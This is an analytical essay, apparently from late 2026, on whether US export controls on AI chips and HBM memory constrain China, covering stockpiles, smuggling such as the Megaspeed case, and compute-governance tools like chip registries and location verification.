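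*After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) predicts that Congress will pass two bills to tighten export controls. The AI Overwatch Act would keep Blackwell chips out of China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would ban exports to China of all immersion lithography machines made by the Dutch company ASML.

### Why memory may limit China more than logic

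SMIC, China's largest foundry, can already make logic dies for a useful AI chip. It cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that TSMC uses, so it prints the finest layers in several exposures on older immersion machines. This is slow and produces many faulty dies. In February 2025 the Financial Times reported that Huawei's yield on AI chips had reached almost 40%, up from about 20% a year earlier. At 40%, Huawei pays for two and a half dies for each one that works, but it can throw away the faulty ones before packaging.

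HBM production has more points of failure. ChinaTalk's *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* divides the problem into the DRAM dies, the base die and the packaging that joins them, each of which limits Chinese makers at a different generation of HBM. Huawei's Ascend 910C has two logic dies and eight memory stacks. With eight layers per stack, each chip needs 64 working DRAM dies, and a single bad layer can ruin a stack.

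Huawei also had a large reserve of foreign logic dies. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025), a digest of research by SemiAnalysis, puts it at more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC, enough for about 1.45 million Ascend 910C chips. SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to use up the dies by about mid-2026. SMIC can make replacements at some cost, but no Chinese company was making HBM in volume when supplies of it ran low.

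### How long could the stockpile last?

Chinese companies began stockpiling HBM in early 2024 in anticipation of export controls, and accounted for about 30% of Samsung's HBM sales in the first half of that year, according to a source quoted in Asia Business Daily's *Huawei, Baidu and Other Chinese Companies Stockpile Samsung Electronics HBM*. When BIS published the rule on 2 December, it delayed compliance with some parts until 31 December (Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*). Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to Chinese customers that month.

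To turn the stacks into AI chips:

AI chips = HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip × packaging yield

SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung sold China a total of 11.4 million memory stacks. It also estimated that Huawei had 13 million stacks from all suppliers, enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs, according to The Korea Times' *US regulations on China-bound chips to weigh on Samsung Electronics* (2025). That is consistent with the 910C's eight stacks per chip, compared with four for the older Ascend 910B.

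| Estimated stockpile | 910Cs, no packaging losses | 910Cs, 80% packaging yield | 910Bs, no packaging losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million stacks (Samsung, December 2024) | 875,000 | 700,000 | 1.75 million |
| 11.4 million (Samsung, total) | 1.43 million | 1.14 million | 2.85 million |
| 13 million (all suppliers) | 1.63 million | 1.3 million | 3.25 million |

The 13 million figure may overstate Huawei's share, since Baidu and others were also buying. But the memory and the TSMC dies would each have been enough for a similar number of chips, so the controls passed in 2024 probably had little effect on Huawei's output in 2025.

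The stockpile looks smaller next to American purchases. If each of its 7 million stacks held 16 GB, as in the 910C, it held 112 million GB in total, about as much memory as 390,000 B300s. Amazon's recent order averages more than 390,000 Nvidia chips every five months.

SMIC doesn't publish how many AI dies it makes, but Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026 and up to 1.6 million dies for its whole Ascend range. If all those dies went into two-die chips with eight memory stacks each, Huawei would need 6.4 million stacks a year, almost as many as Samsung shipped in that one December.

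### Can Chinese companies make their own HBM?

CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, is the most likely replacement for Samsung. In October 2026 it planned to begin limited production of HBM3E within two months, according to Reuters' unnamed sources, cited in *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026). They estimated its yield, the share of output that works, at 20–30%, compared with about 70% at SK hynix. In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK hynix's older HBM3. It will probably also cost more than foreign memory. A profit-seeking company would not normally begin production at such a low yield, so CXMT's customers must be very short of memory.

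CXMT has missed earlier targets. It had planned to launch HBM3 in the first half of 2026 but by spring had not ordered equipment or materials for mass production, according to Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*. Digital Today, a South Korean news site, reported that CXMT planned to devote 60,000 wafers a month, a fifth of its capacity, to HBM3. As of 25 November, no Chinese maker was producing HBM in volume (Downing, 2026, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*).

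The number of wafers matters even more than the yield. The next table assumes 550 dies per wafer, eight layers per stack and eight stacks per AI chip. Yield here means the share of all possible stacks that work. The smaller wafer volume in the table is the capacity of an HBM packaging line that another Chinese company, XMC, set out to build, according to *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* (Tom's Hardware).

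| HBM wafers per month | AI chips per year at 25% yield | AI chips per year at 70% yield |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 77,000 | 217,000 |
| 60,000 | 1.5 million | 4.3 million |

If CXMT reached 60,000 wafers, it could supply memory for more chips than Huawei planned for 2026, even at CXMT's current yield. At 3,000 wafers, memory would hold Huawei back even if CXMT matched SK hynix's yield. To reach 60,000, CXMT would have to give up a lot of ordinary DRAM, which is extremely profitable now, so it may need government pressure or support.

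Packaging could also hold back Chinese developers. JCET, a large Chinese packaging company, has shown a design that would give an HBM3E stack a bandwidth of 960 GB per second, close to the 1,000 GB per second of each stack in Nvidia's B300. But Wccftech reports that JCET lacks the means to manufacture it. The December 2024 export rule made stacking equipment harder to import, and Chinese toolmakers are developing their own.

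Huawei says it now has its own HBM and ships it in its chips, but Downing notes that it has not named the supplier. Outsiders therefore can't judge how much more HBM Huawei can get. In September 2026 Huawei brought forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by three quarters, but admitted that it could not meet demand (Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*).

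Huawei plans to launch that chip, the 960DT, in early 2027 with 288 GB of memory and 9.6 terabytes per second of bandwidth, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). For a model with 100 GB of active weights, it could make at most 96 passes per second, compared with 80 for the B300 and about 220 for Rubin. The 960DT would therefore have faster memory than the B300, which Nvidia began shipping in mid-2025. These specifications don't establish whether Huawei can make the chip in large numbers.

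Prices suggest that the shortage is real. Huawei, Cambricon and two smaller Chinese designers raised their AI chip prices by 20–50% in September, Popa reports, and Chinese companies pay several times the normal price for HBM from unofficial sellers. Part of the increase comes from the worldwide rise in memory prices, which would have reached China even without export controls.

### Renting abroad

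A Chinese developer can use a chip without bringing it into China. A data centre in Malaysia can buy Nvidia systems, and the developer can send its data there and get a trained model back. Before November 2026, American rules left much of this unrestricted, although the law firm Morrison Foerster says the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now makes contestable claims about whether some earlier arrangements were legal.

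At the December hearing on export controls, Senator Tim Scott cited reports of Chinese developers remotely using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). All three countries are on the new licensing list.

The rental rule could hold Chinese developers back more than the licence requirements for chip shipments to China, because rented Blackwells are far better than anything a Chinese company can legally import. However, the rule applies to exporters when they know what the data centre will do. A Chinese developer might evade it by using a company registered elsewhere to hide its identity, or by renting fewer than 750 H200s' worth of chips from each of several unconnected operators. Small, separate clusters would be nearly useless for one large training run but adequate for serving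 users and running small experiments.

### Smuggling and the Megaspeed case

Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If the middle estimate is right, smugglers brought in several times as many chips in all of 2024 as the number of H200s Nvidia sold to China under license in the July 2026 quarter.

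On 3 December 2026 Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He said that Nvidia had complied with the controls. McGuire reports that Huang said he became aware of possible smuggling around 2025.

Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. According to a *New York Times* investigation summarised by McGuire, Megaspeed's ownership passed to a new Singaporean company in November 2023, three weeks after the United States extended its chip controls to Chinese-headquartered companies worldwide. Four days later, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It had no customers and ended that year with $5.7 million in cash. It then won a commitment from Alibaba, raised billions of dollars and bought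 billions of dollars' worth of AI chips.

Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed kept getting chips from Nvidia's other customers. One of its main suppliers was Aivres, the American affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the Entity List. McGuire points out that the controls don't stop companies from selling AI chips to Chinese firms inside the United States.

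Huang said that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips into China, and the Justice Department is also investigating (The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026)). He did not tell the senators how many chips Megaspeed had received, which makes it hard to say how much computing power Chinese developers gained. Where the chips are now also matters, because Alibaba may have been able to rent chips in Southeast Asia legally at the time, but moving them into China without a licence would have been illegal.

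### Do the controls preserve an American lead?

The best evidence that the controls work is the difference in hardware. Huawei's 910C performs about 780 trillion 16-bit operations per second and Nvidia's B300 about 2,500 trillion, so the 600,000 910Cs that Huawei planned for 2026 would have the 16-bit computing power of about 190,000 B300s. Amazon alone expects to receive more than 190,000 Nvidia chips every quarter. China has other chip designers, but even twice Huawei's planned output would be small next to the American total.

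Chinese developers have also complained about the shortage. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the chip embargo, not money. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote huge amounts to research. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years at 20% or less. These complaints fit Huawei's admission and CXMT's decision to produce at such a low yield, though they could be partly an excuse.

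Critics argue that the controls are creating a Chinese chip industry that will eventually make them ineffective. In May 2025, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang called the controls a failure and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50%. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, reports that the two Chinese companies are set to dominate as Nvidia retreats. Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect Chinese designers to take nearly all of the market.

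Market share is a poor measure of self-sufficiency. Suppose Chinese companies want 2 million AI chips, and Chinese factories can make 600,000. If Nvidia supplies the rest, Chinese chipmakers have 30% of the market. If Nvidia then leaves, their share rises to 100%, even though they make no more chips than before and buyers are 1.4 million short.

The controls have given Chinese buyers a reason to accept worse chips and pay CXMT to learn how to make HBM. If Huawei could buy Samsung's memory freely, it would have little use for stacks that perform worse and cost more. But China was spending heavily on semiconductors long before 2022, and its import limits show that it would protect Huawei even if the United States lifted the controls. The controls have probably sped up a programme that China would have pursued anyway.

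Export controls on chipmaking tools make it harder for China to replace foreign chips. SMIC could raise its yield and cut its costs if it could buy extreme ultraviolet machines, and CXMT must either get foreign tools for stacking memory chips or wait for Chinese ones. If the United States restricted only finished chips, Chinese factories would have both the incentive and the means to replace them, so controls on tools support the case for controls on chips.

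### What Chinese models reveal

Chinese models are much closer to the frontier than Chinese hardware is. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro show that Chinese developers can still train very large models. The best open-weight models, which are Chinese, trail the best American models by some months.

The effects of the controls are delayed, so this doesn't show that they have failed. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, a chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the first rule. Other developers have used stockpiled chips or rented newer ones abroad. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Huawei's chips, run into persistent technical problems and gone back to Nvidia's. Models released in 2026 are therefore weak evidence of what Chinese developers could do with Chinese chips alone.

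Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, makes the performance of Chinese models an even less reliable guide to the effect of export controls. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Like better algorithms, distillation can hide part of a hardware gap. It can't account for all of a model's performance, because the developer still has to train a large model of its own first.

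There is also no good earlier period for comparison. The first rule came only weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the whole race to build commercial chatbots has taken place under export controls.

The controls probably matter more after training. H200s serve a model as large as Kimi K3 very inefficiently, so Moonshot can't serve it cheaply on any Nvidia chip legally available in China, while American companies can run the same open model on the newest racks. A shortage of chips also limits how many experiments a developer can run and how many agents it can offer its customers, and neither limit would show up clearly in a benchmark score.

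The controls appear to have substantially cut computing power in China and slowed its best models by a smaller, unknown amount. The effect should have grown in 2026 as the stockpiles ran down, and the rental rule should add to it in 2027. CXMT could reverse much of this if it moves from limited production to tens of thousands of HBM wafers a month. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* gives 2027 as a possible date for mass production, but CXMT's earlier delays make a later date more likely.

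## What does a concentrated supply chain let governments control?

American export controls on chips and HBM depend on a few companies, nearly all in the United States or in places that cooperate with it. Governments could also use these companies to find out who is training the largest AI models or to stop a developer that breaks a safety law. Researchers call this compute governance.

### The case for regulating hardware

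*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that four features of AI hardware make it easier to regulate than anything else AI developers need. One is that large clusters are hard to hide. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and OpenAI's planned 4.25-gigawatt campus in Ohio would draw about 170 times as much. Another is that inspectors can count chips and calculate their computing capacity, whereas nobody has a good way to measure a research team's talent.

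Only a few companies can make advanced AI chips, so regulators have few companies to supervise. A chip's owner can also keep other people from using it, and two developers can't use the same chip at full capacity at once. But anyone who gets a copy of an algorithm or a trained model can make more copies for almost nothing. In the 1970s the American government tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm, and failed.

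Sastry and colleagues want regulators to watch training as well as use. Running one copy of a finished model takes far less hardware than training it, and thieves can steal the weights, so a government that waits until a dangerous model is in use may never find all the copies. But a regulator that watches only the biggest clusters could miss a specialised model with dangerous abilities, because specialised models can take much less computing power to train. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took far less than a large chatbot.

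Governments could use hardware to learn who is building what, to enforce rules, or to steer chips towards particular users. The United States already steers chips by capping H200 sales to China at half of American sales. Sastry and colleagues disagree about which of their proposals would be wise.

### What can each company see and refuse?

| Companies | What they can observe | What they could refuse | Main legal authority |
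|---|---|---|---|
| Toolmakers, such as ASML | Which factories have which machines | Machines, spare parts and repairs | Netherlands, Japan, United States |
| TSMC | Each customer's designs, wafers and packages | Manufacturing and packaging | Taiwan, United States |
| HBM makers | How many stacks each customer buys | Memory | South Korea, United States |
| Nvidia | Direct buyers, serial numbers and sites it supports | Sales, repairs and software updates | United States |
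| Cloud companies | Who pays, for how many chips and for how long | Access to the chips | The countries where the company and its data centres are |

The United States has some authority over foreign toolmakers, TSMC and the HBM makers because it applies its export rules to many foreign goods made with American technology. In practice it also needs its allies to impose their own controls. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship an extreme ultraviolet machine to China, and in June 2025 Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its export control list.

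A cloud company can cut off a customer within minutes, but the customer may find another cloud. A toolmaker's refusal to sell takes much longer to have an effect, because a factory can keep using the machines it has, but the factory may have no other supplier. Some toolmakers could act faster. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML could remotely disable its machines at TSMC if China invaded Taiwan.

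Congress is trying to strengthen the first control point. On 8 December 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill, which includes the MATCH Act on chipmaking tools. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, said negotiators had softened the act (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). It would still ban the use of American technology in several important tools that companies can now export to China. The House had not yet voted on the bill.

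A chip manufacturer may not know who will use the chips it makes. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports tighter controls, notes that TSMC came under investigation after its chips turned up in Huawei's Ascend 910B. Reuters reported in October 2024 that TSMC had stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, because a chip Sophgo had ordered matched the one in Huawei's processor. TSMC had the complete design but apparently didn't know who would use the chip. American rules now presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is restricted.

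### Chip registries

A registry would record every advanced AI chip and every change of owner. Chipmakers, sellers and resellers would report each transfer, and auditors could compare the records with the chips they find in a data centre. Each chip would need an identifier that is hard to copy. Tiny random differences in the silicon could work like a fingerprint, but Sastry and colleagues say that nobody has settled how to do this cheaply without damaging the chip.

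A factory could still make "ghost chips" that it leaves out of the registry. But it would need machines and materials that are hard to buy in secret, so inspectors could look for purchases that don't match the factory's reported output.

In the Megaspeed case, a registry would have shown the chips going to a company on Nvidia's own "do not sell" list, if Nvidia's other customers had honestly reported their sales to Megaspeed. But it would not have revealed whether anyone later moved the chips to China.

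SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If each chip accounts for 1.5 to 2.8 kilowatts, that is about 540,000 to 1 million chips, well above the Center for a New American Security's middle estimate of 140,000 for 2024 alone.

No international registry seems to exist yet. The defence bill would make businesses track their chips, which is a step towards an American one.

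Regulators could extend the idea to memory. SK hynix, Samsung and Micron would record each HBM stack, and packaging companies would record which AI chip it went into. The totals should match:

stacks made = stacks in AI chips + stacks in storage + scrapped stacks

HBM is a convenient part to track because it has few uses outside AI chips and similar processors. Tracking it would miss chips that use other memory, such as Cerebras's, and any memory that CXMT makes for Chinese chips. American rules already restrict HBM exports to China, but no public system tracks each stack to the chip it ends up in.

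### Customer checks by cloud companies

Sastry and colleagues suggest that cloud companies should identify anyone who rents a large number of AI chips, as banks must identify their customers. Cloud companies already know how much each customer uses, because they charge for it. At peak speed, 1,000 H100s rented for 30 days can perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ 16-bit operations. A regulator who sees the bill for that rental can therefore rule out a 16-bit training run of 10²⁵ operations without looking at the customer's data.

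The Biden administration proposed identity checks for foreign cloud customers in January 2024 but had not finished the rule when it left office a year later. The rental rule of November 2026 makes some checks unavoidable, because whether it applies depends on who uses a data centre. SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that the rental rule delayed or cancelled, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The defence bill would require the Commerce Department to keep a licence requirement for remote access, so a later administration could not drop it as easily.

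Customers could evade these checks in the same ways they could evade the rental rule, by hiding who owns them or splitting their work between several cloud providers. Each provider would then see only a modest order, so regulators would need to combine the providers' reports.

### How to check where a chip is

Location verification relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. It would work roughly as follows:

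1. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret digital key and records a matching public key.
2. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
4. The server checks the signature against the public key and stops the clock.
5. The server calculates how far away the chip could be.

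The calculation is:

distance ≤ signal speed × (round-trip time − chip's reply time) ÷ 2

Light travels about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 km in optical fibre. Most internet traffic uses fibre, but a cautious inspector would use the higher speed, because a cheat could send part of the signal by radio. If the inspector doesn't know the chip's fastest reply time, leaving it out of the calculation still gives a valid but looser limit on the chip's distance.

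| Round trip, minus reply time | Farthest possible distance | Farthest distance if all by fibre |
|---|---|---|
| 2 milliseconds | 300 km | 200 km |
| 8 milliseconds | 1,200 km | 800 km |
| 13 milliseconds | 1,950 km | 1,300 km |
| 20 milliseconds | 3,000 km | 2,000 km |

Response time can prove that a chip is near a landmark, but not that it is far away. Suppose a company says that its chips are in Singapore, about 2,000 km from Sanya, at the southern end of the Chinese island of Hainan. A chip that answers a landmark in Singapore within 13 milliseconds can't be in Sanya or anywhere on the Chinese mainland. If the answer takes 20 milliseconds, the chip could be in China, or it could be in Singapore on a slow network.

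The method needs much greater precision near a border. Hanoi is only about 135 km from China, so a chip would have to reply to a landmark there in less than a millisecond to rule out that it was on the Chinese side.

Sending the signal through another computer doesn't help a smuggler, because it adds delay. Other methods could work:

- A smuggler who extracts the secret key could put it in a cheap device in Singapore, which would answer for a chip in China. The key therefore has to be very hard to remove from the chip.
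- A hacker could take over the landmark, or someone could lie about where it is.
- The owner could disconnect the chip and never answer. Regulators then know only that it is missing, unless the chip also needs regular permission to keep working.
- A Chinese developer could rent a chip that really is in Singapore. The location check would pass, so it can't replace customer checks.

Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, notes that the basic technique for tracking a chip's location has been demonstrated on current hardware, Nvidia's H100s. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* reports that in December 2025 Nvidia announced technology that could meet some of the proposed American requirements. Reuters described it as optional software that estimates a chip's location from the delay in reaching Nvidia's servers.

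In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, publicly called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said that Nvidia's staff had privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). Nvidia did not confirm this, and Foster has nothing in writing. But the demonstration and Nvidia's own software strongly suggest that basic location checks are feasible. It is much less certain how well they would hold up against a government determined to defeat them.

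### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act is the main American proposal for tracking chips. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) allowed tracking through signals from the chips, regular audits, or certificates from an American-headquartered company that all its chips were accounted for. A June 2026 version gave the Commerce Department up to a year to write the final rule, which could require a report to the department's Bureau of Industry and Security when a check fails (House Rules Committee, 2026).

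Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" audits could be predictable. A company could return smuggled chips before the inspectors arrive, or borrow others to replace the missing ones. This objection doesn't depend on legal experience, which Rehman admits to lacking. Surprise inspections would help, and serial numbers would make borrowed chips easier to spot. Location signals between visits would make it harder still to move chips back and forth.

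If the final law allows a year for the rule, many Vera Rubin systems will have shipped before any requirement takes effect. Nvidia might be able to add location checks to these systems with a software update, but only if their owners install it.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that requiring location features in chips would give attackers a new way to break in. Buyers may also suspect the features do more than governments admit. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, and Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors or kill switches. A location check only needs a chip to sign a number, so designers could keep it separate from any feature that could read the owner's data or turn the chip off. Foreign buyers would still have to trust Nvidia's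 software, as they do now.

### Training thresholds and better algorithms

Some laws apply only to models that took more than a certain number of operations to train. For a typical language model, a rough estimate is:

training operations ≈ 6 × active weights × training tokens

DeepSeek says its V3 model uses 37 billion weights for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. This estimate is below the thresholds in both the European Union's AI Act and California's law on frontier AI. The EU act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ operations, and California's law starts at 10²⁶, including later fine-tuning.

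President Biden's Executive Order 14110 also required developers to tell the government about runs above 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

Better algorithms make fixed thresholds less useful over time. If they cut the computing power needed for a given capability by a factor of six a year, a capability that takes 10²⁷ operations today will take only 10²⁶ in about 15 months. A law with a threshold of 10²⁶ would then miss models as capable as those it first covered.

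Sastry and colleagues reply that developers will also use better algorithms to build stronger models. The most capable models will probably still need the most hardware, so regulators can keep watching the frontier and use the extra time to prepare for when others catch up. But Kaplan reports that most of Anthropic's 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. This makes the reply less convincing for today's thresholds, since a frontier model can fall below them.

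Regulators could lower the threshold, but it would then cover more small developers. They could also consider a developer's total computing power, or test models directly. The European Commission can already treat a model below 10²⁵ operations as a systemic risk for other reasons. A threshold is probably most useful for deciding which models to examine more closely because, unlike a test result, an operation count is available before the model is finished.

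### Would more chip designers make supervision harder?

Regulators who rely on Nvidia's sales records would miss TPUs, Trainiums and OpenAI's own chips. As developers move to custom chips, regulators will need reports from more companies.

But most of those companies share suppliers. A regulator with the records of TSMC and the three HBM makers would see nearly all the leading American chips, whoever designed them. Each additional designer would be one more customer in the same records.

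New suppliers would weaken this control more than new chip designers would. If Intel packages many AI chips, regulators will need its records too, which should be easy to get because Intel is American. SMIC and CXMT are a harder problem because no government outside China can inspect them. Sastry and colleagues warn that strict controls give countries a reason to build their own supply chains. So as the United States uses TSMC and SK hynix more to restrict China, it can expect to learn less from them about China's chips.

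### The danger of too much control

A government that can find every large AI cluster could also use that knowledge to target political opponents or favour certain companies. Thieves would want its records, which would show how much hardware each developer has and perhaps what it is training next.

Some proposals go much further than keeping records. Sastry and colleagues discuss chips that connect at full speed only to an approved group of other chips, so nobody could join them into a larger cluster. They also discuss chips that stop working unless a regulator renews their licence, and requiring several parties to approve large training runs, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one person to unlock them. An attacker who broke into a licensing system could turn off a country's AI services. Under a multi-party approval rule, any one party could block harmless research by withholding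 approval.

The companies already have a lot of this power. Nvidia allocates scarce systems without publishing a rule, and a cloud company can end a customer's access. Public supervision could make the companies more accountable, but it could also help a government take over their power. Sastry and colleagues would reduce this danger by exempting small-scale and consumer computing, limiting what regulators learn, reviewing the rules regularly and providing legal safeguards.

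These safeguards are more credible for a registry than for a remote off switch. If someone abuses a registry, private information leaks, which is serious, but hospitals and companies can keep using their chips. An off switch could do harm within seconds, so justifying one would require much stronger evidence of danger and much better security.

### What if production in Taiwan stopped?

Nearly all CoWoS packaging is done in Taiwan, so each month without production there would reduce supply by about 2 million B300-size chips, at TSMC's reported capacity for the end of 2026. A regulator that had planned to control AI through new chips would have almost none to control, and the companies with the most installed hardware would gain an advantage.

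Governments can reduce this risk by supporting packaging plants in Arizona and elsewhere. They would lose little oversight, because TSMC, Amkor and Intel would have to keep the same kinds of records in Arizona, and the United States would have more direct authority over the companies there.

### Could component records verify a slowdown?

If the United States and China agreed to limit how many new AI chips their developers get, inspectors could estimate production separately from HBM records and packaging records, allowing for failed packages in each estimate. If the two estimates differed, someone might be hiding chips or stockpiling parts. Because packaging begins about eight weeks before a chip ships, inspectors could also notice a large increase in production before the chips reached a data centre.

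Public estimates would not be accurate enough. Epoch AI uses low and high figures for TSMC's packaging capacity at the end of 2025 that differ by 10,000 wafers a month, enough for about 1.9 million B300-size chips a year. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates for TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers in 2025 are 4–13% higher than SemiAnalysis's.

A much smaller number of hidden chips could matter. A developer with 100,000 B300s running at 40% of peak speed could complete 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days. Making those chips takes about 6,400 packaging wafers, or 0.5% of the roughly 1.3 million that TSMC may package in 2026.

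Access to the companies' own records would help a lot, but inspectors would also need to count the failed packages and watch someone destroy them. TSMC could package about 21 million chips of this size on 1.3 million wafers. If it reported a yield of 97.5% when the real yield was 98%, it would hide about 104,000 working chips. A cheat would also have to make TSMC's records match those of the memory maker and chip designer, and each extra company adds people who might reveal the secret.

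Stored parts are another problem, because a designer could keep making chips after its memory purchases stopped if an agreement began without a count of its stocks. In January 2026 Nvidia had $3.8 billion of raw materials, and Epoch AI assumes that the part meant for data-centre chips was mostly HBM. That HBM could last around a month at Nvidia's rate of use in late 2025.

The largest gap is the hardware developers already have. Nvidia used an estimated 377,000 packaging wafers in 2025, enough for about 5.9 million B300-size chips. If all of them were B300s, 1% of them together could complete 10²⁶ operations in under three weeks. A limit on new chips would slow the growth of computing power, but component records would not show how anyone uses existing chips.

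A developer could even train much larger models without buying more chips, and the change would not appear in the records of TSMC or SK hynix. Suppose it uses 80% of its hardware to serve customers and 20% for training. If it halves the share that serves customers, it can triple the share for training, from 20% to 60%.

Inspectors would need access to data centres to notice this. Sastry and colleagues suggest that network traffic could help, because chips that serve customers constantly exchange data with the internet, while training usually reads data stored nearby. Reinforcement learning makes the distinction less clear, since the chips spend much of their time producing practice answers. Chips could also keep signed logs of their work, which developers would show to inspectors without revealing the model. This technology was immature when Sastry and colleagues wrote, and it would need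 to work on chips that developers have already installed.

Inspectors would also need access to China's own production, because once Huawei ran out of foreign parts, few of its chips would appear in the records of TSMC, SK hynix, Samsung and Micron. China would have to open SMIC, CXMT and its packaging plants, and would presumably expect the same access to factories in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States.
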